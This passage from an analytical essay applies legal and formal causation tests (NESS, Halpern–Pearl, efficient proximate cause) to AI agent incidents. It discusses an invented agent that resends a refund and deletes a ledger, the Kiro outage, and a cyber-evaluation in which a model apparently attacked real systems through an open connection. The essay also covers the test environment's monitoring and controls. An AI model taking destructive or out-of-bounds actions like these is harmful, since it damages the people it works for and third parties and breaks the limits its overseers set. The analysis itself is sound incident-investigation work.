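Anthropic was investigating a product it sells and a test it ran, and a business partner was involved. The July finding was favourable to the product, but that alone doesn't show bias, since the company was trying to disclose the incidents quickly and hadn't yet done the experiments. Its interests also conflict with each other. Blaming the model takes some attention off the people who left the connection open, and Anthropic cites the difficulties it found as a reason to slow the development of frontier AI.

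The September verdict on Mythos 5 is more credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest. An outside reviewer should look harder at the claims that favour the company, such as that newer models have improved and that current training methods can probably fix these problems.

AISI was in the opposite position. It doesn't sell the model, but it chose to open the connection, so a finding against the model could draw attention away from that choice. Its conduct is somewhat reassuring. AISI (2026) presents alignment as one dimension of the incident and insists that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that AISI put in place before resuming most of its evaluations.

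The two October studies are also less independent than they look. AISI and Anthropic shared and discussed their findings during the work. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5, an Anthropic model, both to run their simulations and to classify the results, including its own. Any agreement between the two organisations about Mythos 5 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between investigators who had not shared their findings.

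Both organisations have asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an outside review. Anthropic signed an eight-week agreement that can be extended. It promised METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts. The reports that Anthropic and AISI had published by the end of October include no findings from METR on these incidents.

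METR could not check the September revision from transcripts alone, because the evidence for it came largely from replays, which require the original model. In July, Anthropic was discussing such access as part of the review. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can judge how the model handled the evidence it had, but only someone who can still run Mythos 5 can test whether the edits have the effects Anthropic reports.

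## When either factor would have been enough: the NESS test

Two factors can both look harmless in a replay although between them they did all the damage. In a variant of the refund example, the shop's account holds $900 when the agent sends the $500 refund. The confirmation gets lost and the agent resends without checking, as before, but this time a bug in the payment service also makes it pay the original refund twice. That night the bank settles the day's payments together, finds the account overdrawn, and charges a flat fee. One extra payment would have been enough:

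| Service's duplicate | Agent's resend | Balance after settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | −$600 |
| Yes | No | −$100 |
| No | Yes | −$100 |
| No | No | $400 |

If an investigator replays the run after fixing only the bug or correcting only the agent's decision, the account is still overdrawn. Neither factor passes the but-for test for the overdraft, even though the account would have stayed in credit without the two factors. This is called overdetermination, and it affects only the overdraft. The $1,000 that the customer wrongly received can be divided into two $500 payments, and each factor was a but-for cause of one of them. It is therefore worth checking whether the harm can be divided before turning to another test.

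Some lawyers try to rescue the but-for test by describing the harm in more detail, for instance by saying that both factors were necessary for an overdraft of exactly $600. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that this assumes the answer, since with enough detail anything becomes necessary, even the hat an injured person was wearing. German lawyers have a "formula of alternatives", under which several factors are all causes if removing them together prevents the harm but removing any one does not. But this formula would also count the agent's apology to the customer as a cause, although it had nothing to do with the overdraft, because removing the bug, the resend and the apology together prevents the overdraft and removing any one of them does not.

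### Necessary to a set that was enough

In 1959 the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a better idea, that a factor can matter because it completes a set of conditions that together produce the harm, even if another set would have produced it too. They used this only as a first step, and then picked out the factors that people ordinarily call causes. In 1985 Wright dropped the second step and turned the first into a general test, which he named NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a factor contributed to a result if some set of conditions that really existed was enough to produce the result, and would not have been enough without that factor. Puppe had reached much the same test in German in 1980, without knowing Hart and Honoré's work.

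For the agent's resend, the test takes four steps:

1. List the actual conditions. They include the $900 balance, the refund the shop owed, the service's duplicate, the agent's resend, the nightly settlement, and the absence of any deposit that day.
2. Find a set that includes the resend and was enough for an overdraft. Everything except the service's duplicate will do, because the owed refund and the resend come to $1,000.
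3. Take the resend out of that set. Only the $500 refund remains, and the account can cover it, so the set is no longer enough.
4. Check that events completed the set and nothing interrupted it. Both payments settled, so the resend contributed to the overdraft.

Swapping the resend and the duplicate in the test shows that the duplicate also contributed. The lost confirmation contributed too, because it was necessary to a set of conditions that produced the resend. The apology fails at the third step, because any set that is sufficient with it is also sufficient without it.

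As Wright and Puppe explain, an investigator who leaves the duplicate out of the set still treats it as having happened, and must check that it did not stop the conditions in the set from taking effect.

When only one set of conditions was enough to cause the harm, the NESS and but-for tests give the same answer. Wright therefore recommends starting with the but-for test and applying the NESS test only if a factor fails the first test but still seems to have contributed.

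### When one factor gets there first

In another invented case, which illustrates preemption, an agent clearing storage space deletes the shop's ledger at 14:00. A corrupted maintenance job was due to delete the same ledger at 14:05. The shop would have lost its ledger even without the agent, so the agent's deletion fails the but-for test.

Under the fourth step of the NESS test, only the agent's deletion contributed. The agent's set of conditions was complete because the ledger existed, the agent had permission, and the command succeeded. The job's set was incomplete because it required a ledger to delete at 14:05, and by then there was none. Wright compares a factor like the job to a second fire that reaches a house after the first has burned it down.

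The overdraft would also have been a case of preemption if the bank had settled each payment as it arrived. The first extra payment would then have overdrawn the account and triggered the fee, and the second would have come too late to contribute. An investigator needs the bank's posting times to distinguish the two situations, because the trajectory alone isn't enough.

The time of the loss shows that the agent made a difference here, since without the agent the ledger would have lasted five minutes longer. Timing doesn't work as a test in every case. In a well-known puzzle, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another, unaware of the poison, empties the canteen. The traveller dies of thirst, perhaps later than the poison would have killed him.

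The late job may still affect what anyone has to pay. Wright and Puppe recognize a separate limit on responsibility when the harm would almost certainly have happened anyway, through something for which nobody is responsible. If the corrupted job meets both conditions, the shop may recover little for its ledger, even though the agent deleted the ledger.

### How courts reach similar results

Courts faced this problem in two railway fire cases. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), two fires merged and burned the plaintiff's property, though either alone would have burned it. The Wisconsin court held the railway liable for its fire. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a railway's fire may have merged with others of unknown size. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, reads *Anderson* as requiring proof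 that the railway's fire would have been enough by itself. Wright reads it as requiring only that the fire contributed. The jury instruction that Weigand quotes supports Wright's reading, because its test was whether the fire was "a material or substantial factor" and it did not mention whether the fire was enough alone.

Sometimes no factor is necessary or enough by itself. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), 26 mill owners each released a small amount of sewage into a creek, and together they made the plaintiff's land useless. "No one defendant caused that injury," the New York court wrote. "All of the defendants did cause it." The NESS test explains how both sentences can be true. If it took 15 discharges to cause the injury, each discharge was a necessary part of some set of 15 that was enough. The same reasoning would apply if a fleet of agents together overloaded a server, even though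 no single agent's requests made a difference.

Section 27 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) sets a rule for such cases. When several acts occur, each counts as a factual cause if, without the others, it would have been a but-for cause of the physical harm at the same time. A comment extends the rule to factors that were not enough alone. In its example, seven companies each release one unit of pollution, and five units are enough to do the damage.

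Wright and Puppe welcome the comment but criticise the rule. They argue that it is a modified but-for test and gives no proper way to tell a duplicate cause from one that came too late. Only the words "at the same time" exclude the corrupted job, and those words would not help with the desert traveller. Section 27 also covers only physical harm, so it would apply to an overdraft at most by analogy.

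Weigand notes a limit from *June v. Union Carbide* (2009), in which a federal appeals court stressed that a sufficient cause is one that would have produced the harm, not one that could have. For a software fault, this means the investigator has to show that the bug duplicated this refund, not just that the payment service has a duplication bug.

American courts do not all agree. Wright and Puppe criticise the US Supreme Court for insisting on the but-for test in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a criminal case, though the court left room for exceptions.

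The UK Supreme Court faced a much larger set of factors in *FCA v Arch* (2021), a test case brought by Britain's financial regulator for businesses closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some of their policies covered losses from a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the premises. The insurers argued that the government would have ordered the closures even without cases nearby. The same argument applies to every area, so it would mean that no cases anywhere caused the closures. The court compared the cases of disease to 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. It held that each case that had occurred by the time the government acted was an equal cause of the restrictions.

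The court also overruled a 2010 decision that resembles the overdraft more closely. In that case, a hurricane had damaged a hotel in New Orleans and devastated the city around it. The insurer had avoided paying for much of the lost business because guests would have stayed away even if the hotel had been undamaged. Both rulings concern what particular insurance policies meant, so they don't establish that every small contribution is a cause in law.

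### The test as a set of equations

Computer scientists and philosophers have turned such tests into equations that a program can apply. Each variable stands for a fact and has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Beckers (2021), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, puts the NESS test into this form. Let D be the service's duplicate, R the agent's resend and O the overdraft. Then

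O = D or R

and in the incident both D and R are 1. R = 1 guarantees the overdraft whatever the value of D, and nothing guarantees it once R = 1 is taken out of the set, so the resend is a NESS cause. The same is true of the duplicate.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of 2005, which Beckers calls by far the most influential of its kind, keeps the but-for test but lets the investigator change other variables first. A factor is a cause if the outcome depends on it after some such change. To prevent false positives, there is a second condition. With the factor left as it was, the outcome must still occur if the investigator makes only part of the change, or holds any of the remaining variables at their actual values. In the example, the investigator sets D to 0, and the overdraft then depends on R. With R = 1, it occurs whether D is 0 or 1. The resend is therefore a cause. (In a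 later version, Halpern lets the investigator hold other variables only at their actual values. The duplicate and the resend are then a cause together, and each is part of that cause.)

The ledger needs one more variable. Let A be the agent's deletion, C the run of the corrupted job, J the job's deletion of the ledger, and L the loss of the ledger:

J = C and not A

L = A or J

In the incident, A and C are 1, so J is 0 and L is 1. The agent's deletion guarantees the loss, which makes it a NESS cause. It is also a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, because the loss depends on it once the investigator holds J at 0. The job is not a cause under either definition, because it can cause the loss only when J is 1, and here J is 0.

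The plain NESS test gives the wrong result when the agent behaves well. Suppose the agent leaves the ledger alone and the job deletes it at 14:05. The job could delete the ledger only because the agent hadn't already done so. The agent's restraint was therefore a necessary part of the set that led to the deletion, and it counts as a cause of the loss under the test. Beckers calls this kind of result "unacceptable" and adds a condition to remove it. Under his counterfactual NESS definition, a factor is a cause only if it contributes to the outcome along some route and its opposite would not have contributed to the same outcome along that route or a more direct version of it. Deleting the ledger would have contributed directly, so leaving it alone is not a cause.

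The Halpern–Pearl definition gives an odd result of its own in the following story, which fits one of Beckers's abstract examples. An operator tells an agent to delete the ledger but then switches the agent off, and a job that runs only when the agent is off deletes the ledger instead. Under the definition, the unused instruction is a cause of the deletion, because the investigator is allowed to imagine the agent switched on.

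| Factor | But-for | NESS | Halpern–Pearl (2005) | Counterfactual NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resend, when the duplicate was also enough | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's deletion at 14:00 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The corrupted job at 14:05 | No | No | No | No |
| Leaving the ledger alone, when the job deletes it | No | Yes | No | No |
| The instruction to an agent that was switched off | No | No | Yes | No |

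Beckers's definition gives the sensible answer in every row, but all these answers depend on the equations. If the investigator leaves out J and writes L = A or C, the late job becomes a cause under every definition except the but-for test. The investigator can justify including J with evidence, such as an entry in the job's log showing that it found no ledger to delete.

### Objections

Weigand, a practising lawyer, objects that causal sets include contributions too small to deserve liability, and that few earlier cases support the use of such sets. In the overdraft example, a contribution could be as small as one cent. After the refund it owed, the shop had $400 left. Suppose the service pays an extra $500, and the agent sends no second refund but mistakenly credits the customer one cent. It is true that the extra payment was at least $400. A payment of at least $400 plus one cent is enough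 for an overdraft, and without the cent it might not be, so the cent is a NESS cause.

Wright accepts this, but Puppe would not count a contribution as a cause if it was insufficient by itself and another factor was already sufficient. The American Law Institute instead treats such cases as a matter of liability. Section 36 of the Restatement exempts a trivial contribution only if the harm was overdetermined. If the account would not have gone below zero without the cent, that contribution would not be exempt.

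That is a reasonable answer for courts, which can dismiss a trivial claim. Investigating an agent is harder because a trajectory can contain hundreds of steps, many of which may have contributed to the harm. Finding that a step contributed is therefore of little use unless the investigator also reports how much it contributed, using a measure of degree of responsibility.

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, doubt that the test can exclude a factor that came too late. In one of Wright's examples, a collapsed bridge keeps a ship from reaching port, and a second bridge further up the river has also collapsed. Wright says the second collapse did not contribute, because the ship never got that far. Fumerton and Kress reply that the second collapse, together with the ship's position and the lack of another route, still guarantees that the ship won't arrive. In the same way, the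 corrupted job guarantees that no ledger survives past 14:05, whether or not there is one left to delete. To exclude the job, Wright has to require that each step of the causal process took place, but they argue that this defines causation in terms of itself.

Wright conceded that his wording had not been explicit enough, but said he had always meant sufficiency in this causal sense. He and Puppe add that people learn causal laws from observation and experiment. This may not satisfy a philosopher who wants a definition free of causal terms, but Beckers doesn't offer one either, since he assumes from the start that the equations are causal. The lack of such a definition hardly matters for the ledger, because the logs record which process deleted the file.

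There may be no such log of what happens inside the model. Suppose the system prompt tells the agent to close cases within the hour, the customer demands the money at once, and replays show that either pressure alone makes the agent resend. Under Wright's rule for people, a reason contributed to a decision if the person considered it and counted it in favour. The replays of the cyber-test incidents showed that a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of this. The investigator can report that each pressure was enough, but can't yet say whether both operated or one preempted the other, so the objection still holds here.

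### Random models

Fumerton and Kress also argue that the NESS test presupposes a deterministic world. They imagine a bomb set off by the decay of a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years, which happens to explode after five minutes. Planting the bomb was plainly a cause of the damage, but it isn't a NESS cause because no set of conditions guaranteed the explosion. The but-for test gives the right answer here, but both tests fail if a neighbour also plants an ordinary bomb that would have gone off ten minutes later.

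Wright replies that causal laws can be probabilistic and that his account still applies to a partly random world. Puppe suggests counting a factor as a cause if it raised the probability of the harm. Wright rejects this because it would count anything that merely increased the risk beforehand as a cause.

A language model is less random than the bomb. If the same random seed reproduces the same output, the investigator can add the seed to the conditions, which makes the set sufficient again. Most hosted models provide only rates, but even then chance matters mainly before the agent acts. Once the resend is in the log and has settled, its effect on the account follows by arithmetic. So the investigator can use rates for what led up to the recorded action and apply the NESS test from that action onward.

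The rates can also reveal overdetermination. Imagine 200 replays of each combination, all with the confirmation lost. The account ends up overdrawn in 198 runs with both the bug and the careless decision rule, in 196 with only the bug, in 170 with only the careless rule, and in 2 with neither. The probability of necessity is then about 0.14 for the bug and 0.01 for the rule, which would seem to clear them both. Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency: the probability that adding the factor would have produced the harm in a case where both were absent. Under the same assumptions as before, it is

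PS = (P(harm with the factor) − P(harm without it)) / (1 − P(harm without it))

With the other factor absent, the sufficiency score is (0.98 − 0.01) / 0.99 ≈ 0.98 for the bug and (0.85 − 0.01) / 0.99 ≈ 0.85 for the careless rule. Low necessity and high sufficiency suggest that either factor alone would have been enough. They don't show that both contributed, since the corrupted job would also score close to 1 for the lost ledger. Determining whether both contributed requires the record of what happened.

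### Two missing precautions

The hardest cases for agents are those in which two precautions were missing. Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, describes a manufacturer that leaves a necessary instruction off a label and a user who never reads the label. Either omission alone would have kept the user from seeing the instruction. Fischer writes that such cases are very common, that courts often fail to recognise them, and that facts alone can't resolve them.

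In a version with an AI agent, a payment tool's error message might fail to warn that the money may already have been sent, and the agent might ignore the wording of error messages. Fixing only one of these problems changes nothing, because the agent would ignore an added warning, and a more attentive agent would still have no warning to read.

Wright and Puppe once analysed such cases differently but now agree that only the omission that first made the precaution certain to fail was a cause. The tool left the warning out of its message before the agent could ignore the message, so on this rule only the tool's omission was a cause. The rule gives a definite answer, but its finding depends on which omission came first. An engineer who relied on it might repair only the tool, and the next customer would then also get two refunds. It is more useful to report that only correcting both omissions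 prevented the harm in the replays, and to record separately that ignoring the message was a poor decision.

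## Naming one main cause: efficient proximate cause

An insurer that accepts that two factors contributed to a loss must still decide whether to pay for it. Suppose the shop in the refund example has a policy that covers failures of payment software but excludes losses caused by an AI agent's decisions. The lost confirmation and the careless resend were both necessary for the loss. If any covered cause were enough for payment, the exclusion would have little effect, and the coverage would have little effect if any excluded cause could defeat a claim. The doctrine of efficient proximate cause avoids both results by treating one cause as decisive and making coverage depend on that cause alone. Laughlin (2021), in *The Efficient Proximate Cause Doctrine*, reports that most American jurisdictions use the doctrine for property losses, though they disagree about how to identify the decisive cause.

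The doctrine applies only when harm has two distinct causes. In a 2019 Iowa case that Laughlin describes, a squirrel got onto a transformer and set off an electrical arc, which damaged a city's property. The city's insurance policy excluded arcing, so the city argued that the squirrel had caused the damage. The court answered that arcing always has some cause, and that the exclusion would be meaningless if the city could avoid it by naming that cause. An insurer could make the same argument about AI agents, since every decision an agent makes responds to some input. The argument is strong if the input was an ordinary customer request, but weaker for the lost confirmation, which was a defect in a separate system that someone else could have repaired.

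### The trigger and the predominant cause

In *Sabella v. Wisler* (1963), the Supreme Court of California applied the doctrine to a sinking house. A builder had put the house on a filled-in quarry pit without testing the ground. Three years after the Sabella family moved in, the sewer pipe began leaking into the loose fill. One part of the house dropped more than seven inches, and the home's value fell from $18,200 to $10,000. The family's insurance policy covered all physical loss except for listed exclusions, including settling.

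The court held that the policy covered the loss, even though the house had settled. The builder's negligence had led to the broken pipe, and water from the pipe had made the ground settle. The court quoted a treatise that defines the efficient cause as "the one that sets others in motion", even if later causes act more directly. The insurer relied on a California statute that excludes a loss that would not have occurred "but for" an excluded peril. The court refused to read this as the ordinary but-for test, because an insurer could then avoid paying whenever an excluded peril was one necessary cause of the loss.

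The same opinion also called the broken pipe "the predominating or moving efficient cause". That phrase combines two ideas, since the event that starts a chain may not be the most important event in it. The court had to separate them in *Garvey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Co.* (1989). An addition to the Garveys' house had begun to pull away from the main building. Their policy excluded earth movement but not a builder's negligence, and the experts disagreed about how much each had contributed. The trial judge ruled for the owners because negligence was at least one of the causes. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because the owner of a damaged house can nearly always point to some covered factor, so the rule would turn an "all risk" policy into an "all loss" policy.

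The court also said that "efficient proximate cause" means the predominant cause. It worried that people would read "moving cause" literally, as the trigger, and wrongly deny claims. It then sent the case back for a jury to decide which cause predominated. Stanley Mosk, one of the dissenting judges, would have kept the trigger as the test whenever one peril sets off the other. Two years later, in *State Farm Fire & Casualty Co. v. Von Der Lieth* (1991), the court upheld a jury's finding that other people's negligence was the efficient proximate cause of a loss.

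In the refund example, the lost confirmation was the trigger because it led the agent to resend. The agent's tendency to resend without checking resembles the loose fill under the Sabellas' house, because it was there all along and did no damage until something else broke. On this reading, the insurer owes the $500.

If the test is predominance, the insurer has a good argument for blaming the model. Timeouts are routine, one call would have shown whether the payment had gone through, and the frontier models in Li's study almost never repeated an action when only the reply was lost. The shop can answer that the payment tool is supposed to report what happened to a payment. Replays can show that both factors were very probably necessary, but not which one mattered more.

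The trigger test depends on where the chain begins, which makes it less objective than it looks, even though anyone can read the order of events from a log. The trial court in *Sabella* never established whether the pipe broke because the fill had settled, because the builder had closed the joints badly, or both. If the fill settled first, an excluded peril came before the broken pipe, and the court could reach the covered cause only by going back further, to the builder's negligence. An agent can raise the same problem. If it had caused the timeout by flooding the payment service with requests, the trigger would be the agent's own conduct.

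The history before the loss also matters. The court judged the pipe decisive because the house had stood for years with almost no damage from settling. Suppose the shop's payment tool had timed out every week for a year, its old agent had always checked before resending a refund, and the shop had switched to a new model the day before the double refund. The timeout still came before the resend, but only the model had changed. An investigator who reasons as the court did would blame the model, while one who goes by the order of events would still blame the tool.

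### When a later decision displaces an earlier fault

In tort law, a later event that relieves the person responsible for an earlier fault of liability is called a "superseding cause." Most later events don't qualify. Under the California Court of Appeal's test in *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph Company* (1982), a case that the state's Supreme Court later took up, the defendant stays liable if they could have foreseen either the later cause or the type of injury it led to.

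A retry after a timeout is highly foreseeable. Payment services offer idempotency keys because they expect clients to resend requests, so a tool designer who lets a completed payment appear as a timeout should expect some agents to resend it, including some that don't check first. An earlier California Court of Appeal decision (1956) supports the same result, since it finds no break in the chain of causation where a defendant's negligence is "the stimulus" for another person's harmful act. The agent resent the refund because of the timeout, so its decision doesn't displace the tool fault as the main cause.

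An agent's careless decision is still careless when designers could have foreseen it. Foreseeability only stops the company behind the tool from using the agent's mistake as a complete defence. The same reasoning applies to the cyber-test incidents. Test builders isolate a hacking exercise from the internet to keep a model from attacking real systems, so such an attack is a poor reason to excuse whoever left the connection open.

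Foreseeability is harder to judge when an agent does something bizarre. If the agent had responded to the timeout by refunding every customer the shop ever had, few designers would have foreseen it. But they could have foreseen that a false timeout would lead to "payments the shop did not owe", and that description covers even the mass refund. Whether an injury was foreseeable therefore depends on how broadly the investigator describes it, so the finding should state the description. What is foreseeable also changes over time. Once researchers have published how often agents resend, a tool's designer can no longer say that nobody could have expected an agent to do so.

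### A wartime bomb in Exeter

In 1942 a German aircraft dropped a 1,000-kilogram bomb on farmland outside Exeter, and it didn't explode. Contractors dug it up in February 2021, about 200 metres from university halls of residence built after the war. An army team could not safely move the bomb far or steam out the explosive, so it packed 400 tonnes of sand around the bomb and tried to break open the casing without setting off the contents. The whole bomb went off and damaged the halls. The university's insurance policy excluded loss "occasioned by war".

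The trial judge decided that the dropping of the bomb was the sole proximate cause. In *The University of Exeter v Allianz Insurance PLC* (2023), the Court of Appeal preferred his alternative finding that the dropping and the detonation were two approximately equally effective causes. Neither would have damaged the halls without the other. The university lost its claim on either finding because the policy excluded damage caused by the dropping.

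English courts long ago stopped treating "proximate" as meaning last in time. In a 1918 case, a torpedoed ship reached harbour and sank there after three days of wind and waves, but the House of Lords attributed the loss to the torpedo. The test now is whether a cause made the loss inevitable in the ordinary course of events. Following the Supreme Court's ruling in *FCA v Arch*, the Court of Appeal accepted that an intervening human act doesn't usually break the connection between cause and loss unless it was "wholly unreasonable or erratic".

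The trial judge had used that principle to disregard the detonation, which left the bomb as the only candidate. Lord Justice Coulson saw merit in the university's criticism of this method, because removing one of two competing causes always makes the other look decisive. Investigators of agent incidents can make the same mistake by assuming that the agent merely reacted to its tools, which always puts the blame on the tools, or by treating broken tools as a given, which always puts it on the agent.

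The university also argued that the detonation was the "agent of change", since the bomb had lain in the ground for almost 80 years without exploding. Coulson replied that this treated the buried bomb as part of the normal state of affairs. One could equally start with farmland that had no bomb in it, which would make the bomb the first change. The shop's weekly timeouts raise the same difficulty, because someone has to decide what was normal before anyone can say what changed.

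The refund example would probably be decided the same way as *Exeter*. In the invented replays, either factor alone rarely led to a duplicate, but the two together usually did, so only the combination made the loss likely in the ordinary course of events. An important difference is that the agent was careless, whereas nobody criticised the army team. Coulson mentions negligence as something that could break the chain, which is a much lower threshold than "wholly unreasonable or erratic". A careless resend might break the chain if negligence is enough, but probably not if the act has to be wholly unreasonable. The court did not need to choose between the two tests.

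### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, the autopilot disengaged, and the crew reacted wrongly. The aircraft stalled, and the crew never regained control.

According to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), the final report by France's air accident bureau, the BEA, blamed the crash on a combination of small mechanical problems, a crew not thoroughly trained to correct them, and poor communication between the pilots. The investigators didn't need to name a main cause, because their purpose was to prevent the next accident.

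The criminal courts disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were guilty of involuntary manslaughter. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found that they had been imprudent but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) reversed the acquittals and fined each company €225,000, the maximum.

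The appeal court's summary, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), finds that Airbus:

- did not give pilots a cockpit message explaining the origin of the failure in its first seconds
- had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident
- rated the sensor failure as "major" when a rating of "dangerous" would have allowed the grounding of the aircraft
- was slow to warn airlines of the danger

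The court finds that Air France trained its crews inadequately and learned too little from similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. It says that each fault contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation that made the deaths possible.

The companies had argued that the pilots' errors alone caused the crash and broke the causal chain. The court rejected this, and its list of faults helps explain why. If a crew reacts badly because nobody trained it for the failure or told it what was failing, the reaction is a consequence of those omissions, not an independent event. The same reasoning applies to an agent that misreads an uninformative error message, but only to the extent that a better message would have helped. The court had to judge what a better-informed crew would have done, and the trial court had found this kind of link between the faults and the crash uncertain. Someone investigating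 an agent's failure can often test the link by replaying the run with the better message.

Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) quotes the appeal court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This makes sense as a statement about who should answer for the crash. If it means that the pilots' actions played no part, it is hard to reconcile with a list of indirect contributions. In *Crash du vol AF447*, the pilots' union SNPL welcomed the ruling for refusing to reduce the accident to an isolated human error. That position is compatible with the pilots having made errors.

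The ruling may not be final. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, and pointed out that prosecutors and the investigating judges had earlier taken its side. Air France is appealing too, according to France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). The trigger was ice on the sensors, but the parties were arguing about everything after that and about the years before it. Although none of the French courts was applying the insurance doctrine, their disagreement suggests that the order of events does little to settle the main cause.

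### The Kiro dispute

When Amazon blamed the December 2025 outage on misconfigured access controls and not on its coding agent Kiro, it was making a claim about the main cause. According to the Financial Times, Amazon said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper also reported that, according to employees, the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as a human operator, and the engineers hadn't required approval from a second person, which such changes normally need.

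If these accounts are right, the main cause under the trigger test was Kiro's decision to delete the environment, an answer Amazon wouldn't like. In the refund example, the environmental fault came first and prompted the decision. Here the excessive permission was a standing condition, like the loose fill, and set nothing in motion. One could trace the outage back a step further than Kiro's decision, to the engineer who let it work without review.

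Amazon therefore has to rely on the predominance test, and its main argument is that the same misconfiguration could have caused trouble with any tool or with manual work. That is a good reason to fix the permission but a weaker reason to call it the predominant cause of this outage, because it concerns what could have happened in other cases. Amazon's position would be much stronger if it could show that a careful engineer with the same access and information would also have deleted the environment. Its internal postmortem might help to answer this, but the public accounts include neither Kiro's instructions nor what information it had about the environment.

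Kiro's decision wouldn't displace the permission fault either. In a California case on FindLaw, a company's workers negligently left a power-line pole in a driveway, and a motorist drove over it. The court cited the rule that negligence that continues up to the moment of injury remains a cause alongside a third person's later negligence. Likewise, the excessive permission was still in force when Kiro used it. A senior employee of Amazon's cloud business also told the Financial Times that the outages were "entirely foreseeable".

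"User error" usually moves blame from a product to the customer. Here the user was Amazon's own engineer, so the company was accepting fault as an operator while defending a product it sells. Amazon's remedies addressed more than the error it named, because it added mandatory peer review for access to production systems, and a reviewer could stop a bad deletion even if the agent's permissions were still too broad.

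A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping business called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. A briefing note, quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), listed "novel GenAI usage" without established safeguards among the "contributing factors". Fortune, citing CNBC, reports that the reference to AI had been removed from the document before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI. It again said that incident's cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let a user error have too broad an impact. Drafts change for good reasons, so the deletion alone proves nothing. But the list of contributing factors would be more useful to an engineer than "user error".

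### For and against a single named cause

The best argument for naming one cause is that some decisions allow only one answer. An insurer either owes the money or doesn't, and a policyholder shouldn't have to wait for a philosophical debate about what caused the loss. Naming one cause can also help get a repair done, because when an incident goes to two teams, each may wait for the other to act. This is part of the appeal of CARE, which sends a case to the tool's owners if a tool defect came first, and of benchmarks that attribute a failure to the earliest decisive error.

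The argument from repair is less convincing than the argument from insurance, because each repair can have one owner without the harm having one cause. The payment team can fix the lost confirmation, and the agent team can add a forced status check. If the shop names only the tool as the cause, the agent will still resend after the next timeout, and timeouts happen even in well-built systems.

The objection to "predominant" is that nobody can measure it. In *Garvey*, the majority and a concurring judge, Marcus Kaufman, disagreed about an accidental shooting from an earlier case. The majority saw no predominant cause, while Kaufman thought it was clearly the driving. Laughlin quotes a commentator's warning that under this test "[t]he laws of physics will give way to the art of persuasion". She still favours the test because the fairest choice of cause may be neither the first event nor the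 last, but she concedes that juries are likely to sympathise with the policyholder.

Lawyers have long complained about proximate cause. Swisher's *Causation Requirements in Tort and Insurance Law Practice* (2007) cites a Virginia court that called it "deep and muddy water". Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause* suggests treating it as a catch-all for philosophical or policy reasons to limit liability. Courts may need such a catch-all, and they give reasons that a higher court can review. A company that writes "root cause: user error" in an incident report makes the same kind of judgement but doesn't have to defend it.

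When people call a cause predominant, they usually mean that it was the more unusual factor, the more blameworthy one, the easier one to prevent, or the one whose owner ought to pay. These descriptions can fit different factors. In the refund example, the agent's resend was the more blameworthy factor, but a payment service that recognises repeated requests may be the most reliable way to prevent the harm. An investigator can report which factor fits each description, and should name a predominant cause only if a contract or rule requires one.

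Even then, the finding can include the reasoning behind it. For the double refund, this might be that both factors were necessary, that the lost confirmation came first, and that the resend was the main cause because a single call would have prevented it. A reader who thinks payment tools should bear more of the responsibility could reject the judgement about the resend and still accept the facts.

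## Letting one kind of cause decide: concurrent-cause rules and anti-concurrent clauses

When a rule settles in advance which kind of cause decides a claim, the insurer doesn't need to pick a main cause. The insurer pays under a concurrent-cause rule if any covered cause contributed to the loss, but pays nothing under an anti-concurrent clause if any excluded cause contributed. If the shop's policy covers payment software but excludes an AI agent's decisions, the shop recovers its $500 for the double refund under a simple concurrent-cause rule and nothing under an anti-concurrent clause.

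### When one covered cause is enough

The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Partridge* (1973). Wayne Partridge had filed down the trigger mechanism of his pistol so that it would fire at a light touch. While shooting at jackrabbits from his car, he drove off the road to keep one in the headlights. The car hit a bump, the pistol went off, and the bullet paralysed his passenger, Vanida Neilson.

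Partridge had two State Farm policies. His car policy covered injuries arising out of the use of the car, up to $15,000. His homeowner's policy covered his general liability up to $25,000 but excluded injuries "arising out of" the use of a motor vehicle. State Farm argued that the policies could not overlap, so only the car policy applied. The court made State Farm pay under both, reasoning that filing the pistol's trigger was enough to make Partridge liable. If he had lent the pistol to a friend who then drove badly, the homeowner's policy would have covered Partridge and the friend's car insurance would have covered the friend. The court saw no reason for the result to change when one person had done both.

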